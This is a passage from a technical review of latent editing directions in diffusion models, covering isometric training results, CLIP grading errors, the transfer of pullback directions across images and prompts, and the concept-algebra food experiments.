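In two dimensions, with both eigenvalues equal to 1, this equals 2/4 = 0.5. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1 it rises to 10/16 = 0.625, so the loss penalises uneven stretching. Multiplying both eigenvalues by 10 doesn't change the value. Hahm and colleagues apply the loss only to the noisier half of the timesteps, where the spherical approximation is reasonable.

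Perceptual path length (PPL) measures smoothness. It is the average LPIPS distance between pictures a small step apart, divided by the square of the step size. The condition number compares the strongest and weakest stretching. Linear separability measures how far a flat boundary falls short of separating the starting noises of, say, faces with an attribute from those of faces without it. Lower is better for all four measures, and each cell gives the value before and after isometric training.

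| Model | FID | PPL | Condition number | Linear separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, pixel diffusion | 15.89 → 16.18 | 648 → 455 | 497 → 180 | 1.91 → 1.51 |
| Portraits, latent diffusion | 10.79 → 11.46 | 439 → 397 | 322 → 198 | 2.38 → 2.15 |
| Churches | 10.56 → 12.10 | 2,028 → 1,559 | 375 → 217 | not measured |
| Bedrooms | 11.95 → 12.02 | 4,515 → 3,809 | 320 → 186 | not measured |
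| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.19 → 10.50 | 126 → 101 | 155 → 107 | not measured |

The paths became smoother on every dataset, by 30% for the pixel-based portrait model and about 10% for the latent one. Image quality fell slightly in most cases and clearly for churches. The spherical geometry also mattered. When Hahm and colleagues treated the coordinates as flat, perceptual path length (PPL) on portraits fell only to 619.

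These results support the claim that geometry causes abrupt changes, but a smooth path can still change several attributes at once. For example, a path that gradually turned a young man into an old woman could have a low PPL. Linear separability is a more relevant measure, and it improved moderately on portraits. Even with a flat boundary for each attribute, though, crossing one boundary can still change other attributes. The most relevant evidence is a pair of example grids that vary age and gender. After isometric training, the model drew a young man and an old woman where the original model had failed to.

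The argument that isometry separates attributes also has a gap. Hahm and colleagues assume that h-space contains perpendicular directions for meaningful attributes, which an isometry would match to perpendicular directions in the noise. But rotating a space preserves all its distances and angles, so the loss is the same whether a pair of axes separates age and gender or mixes them. The impossibility theorem for VAEs describes the same ambiguity. An exact isometry is also impossible if the bottleneck has fewer dimensions than the noise, as in the portrait model of Haas and colleagues, because a map into a smaller space must flatten some directions completely.

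Hahm and colleagues expect their method to leave discrimination caused by a biased dataset unchanged.

### When the grader makes the error

Some apparent side effects may be errors by CLIP, the model that grades the edits. CLIP learned from pictures and captions in which glasses and age probably also go together. If glasses alone make a face match "old person" better, an edit that adds only glasses will still seem to age people. This could explain part of the 0.68 that Haas and colleagues measured.

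Photographs of the same people with and without glasses would show how much glasses alone change CLIP's age score. If real glasses raised it by 0.2, about 0.48 of the 0.68 increase would remain unexplained. Another grader is useful only if it doesn't share CLIP's associations. Human raters may share them, since people also judge age partly by glasses, so known ages or wrinkle measurements would be better.

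Leaving out this check can also make a correction look better than it is. Projection might reduce the age score by removing whatever CLIP associates with age, while leaving the face just as wrinkled. dSprites records the true size and position of every shape, so a grader can't introduce this kind of error there.

### Attributes that never varied separately

Whether a side effect counts as an error also depends on the edit's purpose. A user might want to see the same person with glasses, or a typical person who wears glasses. In the second case, the edit should also make the person look older, because people who wear glasses are typically older.

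The basic slider objective makes images that fit "old" more frequent. If the model's old people are mostly men, it makes men more frequent too, and a slider that learned this shift would be meeting its objective. Preservation prompts change the objective so that age varies while the attributes named in the prompts stay fixed.

For some pairs of attributes, it makes little sense to hold one fixed while changing the other. An age edit that kept skin smooth and hair brown would leave out much of what makes a person look old. Glasses can be separated from age if the training data includes enough photographs of young people wearing them. In that case, a direction that still mixes the two doesn't make use of information that was in the data.

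The case is harder if the training data contain almost no young people with glasses. Two models could then give the same results for every common kind of face but completely different results for them, and the training images would give little reason to prefer either model. This problem doesn't arise in toy datasets, because they contain every combination of factors.

Projection has a similar limit. If the cosine between the glasses and age directions is $\rho$, projecting out the age direction leaves the glasses direction with $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its original length.

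| Cosine between the directions | Length left after projection | Multiplier needed to restore the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7.1 |

The larger multiplier also magnifies any error in the estimated direction. At a cosine of 0.99, a small error that was harmless before the projection becomes seven times as large, and the apparent effect of glasses alone may be mostly noise. If the two directions coincide exactly, the projection leaves nothing, and an editor would need other pictures, such as young people with glasses, to find a separate direction for glasses.

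## Tests of transfer to other images, prompts and subjects

An edit that works cleanly on the portraits a researcher tried may still fail on another face, on a different subject such as a church, or with a different prompt, such as "a doctor" instead of "a person". Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, a smile offset works on many faces because every face has a mouth, usually in about the same place, but a church has no corresponding feature for it to change.

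Most published examples, including those of Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues, show directions transferring between faces but give no count of failures. Park and colleagues measured how closely the directions found for different images agree.

### Comparing the directions of two images

The pullback method of Park and colleagues gives each noisy image its own leading directions, each with a counterpart in h-space. The 50 strongest counterparts span a subspace, which contains the bottleneck changes that small changes to that image produce most readily. To compare two images, Park and colleagues compute the principal angles between their subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the fiftieth. The distance between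 the subspaces is then

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k\theta_k^2}.$$

A floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees, and the distance between them is 0.52 radians. Two 50-dimensional subspaces are 0 apart if they coincide and 11.1 apart if every principal angle is a right angle. In a bottleneck with 32,768 numbers, two random subspaces of this size would be about 10.9 apart, so if images agree, their subspaces should be clearly closer than that.

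Park and colleagues averaged the distance between subspaces over pairs drawn from 15 images, and they plot the averages without giving the numbers. The subspaces are most similar at timestep $T$ and become less similar as denoising proceeds.

In this method, reusing a direction on a new image means projecting its h-space counterpart onto that image's subspace. A direction at 60 degrees to that subspace keeps half its length. At $T$, transferred directions had consistent effects on other images, but at $0.6T$ the results were poor. Fine attributes, such as expression, are changed by the later edits, so these changes are harder to reuse. A fixed smile offset in h-space does transfer between faces, but it is applied over many steps from $T$ onwards and doesn't have to lie in an image's leading subspace.

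### Why the directions move apart

Park and colleagues do not test a cause, but a perfect denoiser would behave in a similar way. Such a denoiser estimates the clean image as the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Two formulas in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, one for this average and one for the spread around it, combine to give

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

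The estimate therefore responds most strongly along the directions in which the clean image is still uncertain. Near $T$, almost any training image could have produced the noisy one, so the covariance is nearly that of the whole dataset, and the leading directions are nearly the same for every image. Later in denoising, they differ more between images. If the noisy image already shows a bearded man facing left, the shape of his beard may still be uncertain. If it shows a child, the fringe may be.

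The formula makes Park and colleagues' result unsurprising but does not prove it, because the formula describes the response of the estimated image, while they measure the response of the bottleneck. They also find that the leading directions contain mostly broad patterns at early timesteps and more fine detail later, which fits the same account.

The distance is also limited because it compares whole subspaces rather than the individual directions inside them. Two images could have identical subspaces, yet the direction that adds a smile to one might age the face in the other. A small distance means that a direction can be carried over with little distortion, but checking whether it keeps its meaning requires looking at the edited pictures.

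In a control experiment, Park and colleagues found that adding a random direction to the noisy image damaged it. When they first projected the random direction onto the leading subspace, they got recognisable edits, such as changes of pose, without the damage. Random mixtures of the leading directions therefore also give clear edits, at least in the examples shown. A similar test was missing for PCA on portraits. The subspace as a whole seems to hold plausible changes, and the individual axes may be no more correct than other directions within it.

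### From faces to churches and bedrooms

Haas and colleagues repeated their two unsupervised methods on diffusion models trained on churches and on bedrooms. This tested whether the methods for finding directions transfer to other subjects. They did not apply directions from the face model to these models. Each model has its own weights, so the same 32,768 numbers would mean something different in each. Both the principal components and the Jacobian directions were harder to interpret than on faces.

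The evidence consists of pictures, without ratings or scores, and the presentation favours faces. Haas and colleagues show the first five components for churches and bedrooms, regardless of their effects, but their main figure for faces shows a selection. Selection can't explain the whole difference between faces and the other subjects, because the paper also shows the two strongest components for faces, which clearly change pose and gender.

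Their own explanation, that the face photographs are aligned, makes sense given the form of the directions. A fixed offset contains separate numbers for each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck's grid. In aligned portraits, the same cells cover the mouth in each picture, whereas a bed can be anywhere in a picture of a bedroom. If the bed is on the left in half the pictures and on the right in the other half, an average direction for "red bed" would add about half the necessary change to each side. That would be too little for the bed, and it would also tint whatever is on the opposite side.

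Asyrp partly supports this explanation, because its small network applies the same calculation at every position and turned churches into department stores. But Asyrp also started its search from a text description, so the two results differ in more than the treatment of position. A cleaner test would be to train a portrait model on faces shifted at random within the frame and run PCA on it again. If the components became as hard to interpret as those for bedrooms, alignment would be the cause.

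Park and colleagues found that the leading subspaces at different timesteps were more alike in models trained on celebrity portraits or flowers than in a model trained on ImageNet. They conclude that simpler datasets give more consistent directions. But they compared subspaces across timesteps, so the result does not show that the subspaces for two portraits are more alike than those for two ImageNet pictures. They also ranked the datasets by how simple people generally consider them, without measuring complexity.

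Haas and colleagues could edit portraits by finding a direction at one timestep and adding it at all of them. This relies on the directions staying similar from one timestep to the next, so it would probably work less well in a model trained on more varied pictures.

### From one prompt to another

In a text-to-image model, the leading directions depend on the prompt as well as the image. Park and colleagues took 50 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared the subspaces each one produced in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Captions with higher CLIP similarity produced closer subspaces. CLIP similarity accounted for much more of the variation in distance between subspaces early in denoising than later.

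Different prompts share more directions as denoising goes on. The distances between their subspaces stay very large until about $0.7T$ and then shrink. Only similar prompts have similar directions early on, but the wording matters less later, and the subspaces of even unrelated prompts move closer together.

| What changes | Near $T$ | Later in denoising |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Subspaces most alike | Subspaces move apart |
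| The prompt (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | Subspaces far apart, less so for similar prompts | Subspaces move closer together after about $0.7T$ |

Choosing a timestep therefore involves a trade-off, because early timesteps suit a direction that has to work on many images and late ones suit a direction that has to work under many prompts. In Stable Diffusion the choice is further limited, because directions found at $T$ caused sudden, drastic changes in pictures with a main object. Landscapes could be edited at any timestep. For other pictures, Park and colleagues used $0.7T$ and $0.6T$, by which point the unconditional models already showed less agreement between images.

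The prompt can also completely dominate the directions' effects. When Park and colleagues computed the directions with the prompt "zebra", the five leading ones all made the animal in the picture look like a zebra. These directions are mutually perpendicular, so perpendicular directions evidently don't have to correspond to separate attributes. With the prompt "chimpanzee", the effects differed more, though all related to chimpanzees.

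Prompt-based directions also failed on some subjects. Turning a giraffe into a tiger gave poor results, which Park and colleagues attributed to the large difference in shape. Prompts about a pose or an action sometimes changed the animal's or person's identity, and some edits altered the background.

The method recomputes its directions for every prompt, so these measurements don't show how well a stored direction works when the wording changes. The evidence on that is weaker. Example pictures show age directions for "person" working on related nouns, but concept sliders trained for "person" have no separate scores for prompts such as "doctor". The phase changes in text embeddings also suggest that a direction that works near one prompt may not work far from it.

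### Objections to the pullback metric

All of Park and colleagues' comparisons depend on measuring changes to the noisy image by their effect on the bottleneck. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* proves that shortest paths are always cross-fades when changes are measured by their effect on the finished image instead. The proof works because DDIM-style generation pairs each noisy image with exactly one finished image, so some path through the noisy images always produces the straight line in pixel space, which is a cross-fade.

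The proof therefore needs a map that can be reversed everywhere, but the map into h-space usually isn't reversible everywhere. In the CelebA portrait model, it reduces 196,608 numbers to 32,768, so many noisy images share the same bottleneck activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bottleneck holds five times as many numbers as the input, so the noisy images map to only a thin, curved part of h-space. A straight line between two points in that part will generally leave it. The paper contrasts diffusion models with VAEs because a VAE's latent space is smaller than the image, so its shortest paths can bend. It describes Park and colleagues' work only as geometry on "lower-dimensional latent codes".

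A second reason the objection doesn't apply is that it concerns shortest paths between images, whereas Park and colleagues rank directions at a single noisy image and then compare subspaces. A metric that is useless for finding paths could still rank local directions sensibly.

The map into h-space can also miss changes to an image, because skip connections let information bypass the intermediate layers, as Saito and Matsubara (2025) point out in *Be Tangential to Manifold*. In the portrait model, a noisy image can change in at least 163,840 independent ways without any first-order effect on h-space. Park and colleagues' metric gives all these changes a length of zero, even if they alter the finished picture. The same edit may therefore affect the colours or backgrounds of two images differently, even when the images are close in h-space.

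Saito and Matsubara replace the bottleneck with the score, which is the noise prediction multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Their metric measures a change $v$ to the noisy image by

$$\|v\|^2_{\text{score}}=v^{\top}J_s^{\top}J_s\,v,\qquad J_s=\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x_t}.$$

Under this metric, a change that turns one plausible noisy portrait into another is short, while one that makes the picture implausible is long. The first is short because the added difference isn't noise, so the noise prediction hardly changes. Useful editing directions would therefore be among the shortest under this metric, whereas Park and colleagues look for the longest under theirs. The covariance formula above implies that the short directions are largely those in which the clean image is still uncertain.

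The score has as many dimensions as the noisy image, so a metric based on it doesn't miss changes that bypass the bottleneck. Shortest paths under this metric are straight lines in the space of scores, but not necessarily cross-fades in pixels. Saito and Matsubara tested the metric on blending between images and on correcting classifier-free guidance, but not on attribute directions. They reported more natural blends and better FID. Repeating the comparison of 15 images with this metric's short directions would show whether the divergence over time is a property of the images or only of the bottleneck.

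*The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* instead measures how much the whole distribution of possible clean images changes as the noisy image and the timestep change. It uses this measure to define a distance between two pictures, based on adding just enough noise to erase one and then denoising towards the other. Over 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, this distance had a correlation of only −0.07 with LPIPS, the usual measure of damage from an edit. The distance compares finished pictures and does not provide directions for editing single attributes.

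### Concept algebra

A concept may need a subspace rather than a single direction. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) proposes that text-to-image models encode concepts this way, and shows examples in Stable Diffusion. Style, for instance, would occupy one subspace, with photorealism and painting as different points in it.

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, describe the procedure. To find the subspace for style, a user writes prompts that vary the style but keep the content the same, choosing content that the model can draw easily in every style. The model's output for each prompt, which is in effect its noise prediction, gives one vector per prompt. The leading eigenvectors of this set span the subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto it and $s[x]$ the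 model's output for prompt $x$, the edited output at each timestep is

$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-P)\,s[x_{\text{orig}}]+P\,s[x_{\text{new}}].$$

In an edit that turns a photorealistic mall into a painted one, the first term keeps everything about the mall except its style, and the second supplies the style from a prompt for another painted subject. The outputs change with the noisy image, so the edit is not a fixed offset. The subspace is supposed to transfer from the content used to find it to any other content.

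The method requires causal separability, which means that the effect of one concept on the picture must not depend fundamentally on the other. Style and content roughly meet this condition, since most subjects can be painted. Ingredient and cuisine are a harder case, because cooks in different places use the same ingredient differently.

### The food test

Zeng and colleagues applied concept algebra to pictures of food, with the region of the cuisine in the role of style and the ingredient or dish in the role of content. Three of the resulting pictures show the problem clearly:

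- "Bread" moved to Japanese cuisine became sushi with a bread-like texture on top.
- A sandwich moved to Japanese cuisine became a plate made of bread with sushi on it.
- Chicken moved to fast food became a burger in the shape of a chicken.

In other cases, the edits changed the surroundings instead of the food. Edits towards Asian cuisine often added chopsticks or side dishes of rice, and edits towards "boiled" or "poached" often left the main food unchanged. Tests on portraits would rarely reveal this failure, because a portrait usually has only one subject.

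To measure the problem, Zeng and colleagues projected the outputs for many prompts onto the region subspace and checked whether they formed a separate cluster for each region. They used the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance $a$ from its own cluster with its average distance $b$ from the nearest other one:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

A score near 1 means tight, distinct clusters, and a negative score means points lie closer to the wrong cluster. They then normalised the vectors using each ingredient's mean and variance and recomputed the score. They took a large rise as a sign of poor separability, because it means the ingredient had been moving the vectors within the region subspace.

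| Test | Before normalising | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Common ingredients, "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Common ingredients, "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Foods with strong regional ties, bread to Japanese cuisine | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking methods, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

As expected, the foods with regional ties (stir-fry, sushi, bread, pasta, dim sum, curry and tacos) disturbed the region subspace most. But rewording the prompt nearly doubled the first score, even though the ingredients and region stayed the same. The score therefore depends on the prompt's wording, and low separability in this test may be due to that wording rather than to the food.

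### Was the condition or the method at fault?

Zeng and colleagues leave this open. Besides poor separability, they suggest that the model's final output may capture texture better than meaning, and that using one prompt per region may reduce Japanese cuisine to sushi. The model may also have learned only a narrow version of each cuisine. They propose trying activations from the middle of the U-Net, from which they extracted concepts in *Decoding Diffusion*.

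Their measurements point more towards the method than they suggest. Write the model's output for region $z$ and ingredient $w$ as

$$s(z,w)=a(z)+b(w)+c(z,w),$$

where $c$ is the interaction that causal separability rules out. Normalising by ingredient removes any shift that an ingredient causes equally in every region. Such a shift belongs to $b(w)$ and involves no interaction. A large rise in the silhouette score therefore shows that the ingredient's own effect reaches into the region subspace. An interaction would mostly survive the normalisation and keep the second score low.

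This overlap is enough to spoil the edit. Give each output two coordinates, one inside the region subspace and one outside it:

| Output | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Western bread | 3 | 5 |
| Western food in general | 1 | 2 |
| Japanese food in general | 5 | 2 |
| Japanese bread, if the effects simply add | 7 | 5 |
| Concept algebra's edit of Western bread | 5 | 5 |

Going from Western to Japanese food should add 4 to the first coordinate, changing the bread's 3 to 7. Concept algebra instead replaces the 3 with 5, the value for generic Japanese food, which removes part of what made the picture bread. If the lost part concerned shape and the remaining part texture, the result would be something like bread-textured sushi.

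The example is simplified, because a real model applies the edit over many steps and each step alters the next. It still suggests an experiment in which the projected difference, averaged over several dishes per region, is added instead of replacing the whole projection. If bread still turned into sushi, the more likely cause would be an interaction or the model's narrow representation of Japanese food. The present numbers don't rule out an interaction, because even the normalised score for bread is only 0.54.

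Normalising did not change the results for cooking methods, so a shift due to the ingredient does not explain them. Boiling may affect each food too differently for one direction to capture it, or the subspace may hardly represent cooking. The second explanation is more likely, because the edited pictures varied little from one method to another.

### Closed datasets and open-ended prompts

Small VAEs allow a much stricter test of transfer. On dSprites, a researcher who thinks that a unit controls horizontal position can check it against all 23,040 combinations of shape, size, orientation and vertical position (3×6×40×32), each of which appears in 32 horizontal positions. The usual scores use only a sample of these images, but a complete check is possible and would reveal a failure that occurred only on small, tilted hearts.

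The VAE test is strict because it can cover every image in a closed dataset. But the VAE was trained on those same images, and a perfect result on them would not show how the unit responds to a star or to two shapes at once. Nobody can test a text-to-image model on every possible prompt, so the best available substitute is to choose a sample before seeing any results and count the failures. If a direction worked on all of ten randomly chosen faces, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Three hundred successes in a row would lower that limit to about 1%, but only for faces like those in the sample. Other subjects, such as bread, churches and doctors, would each need their own sample.
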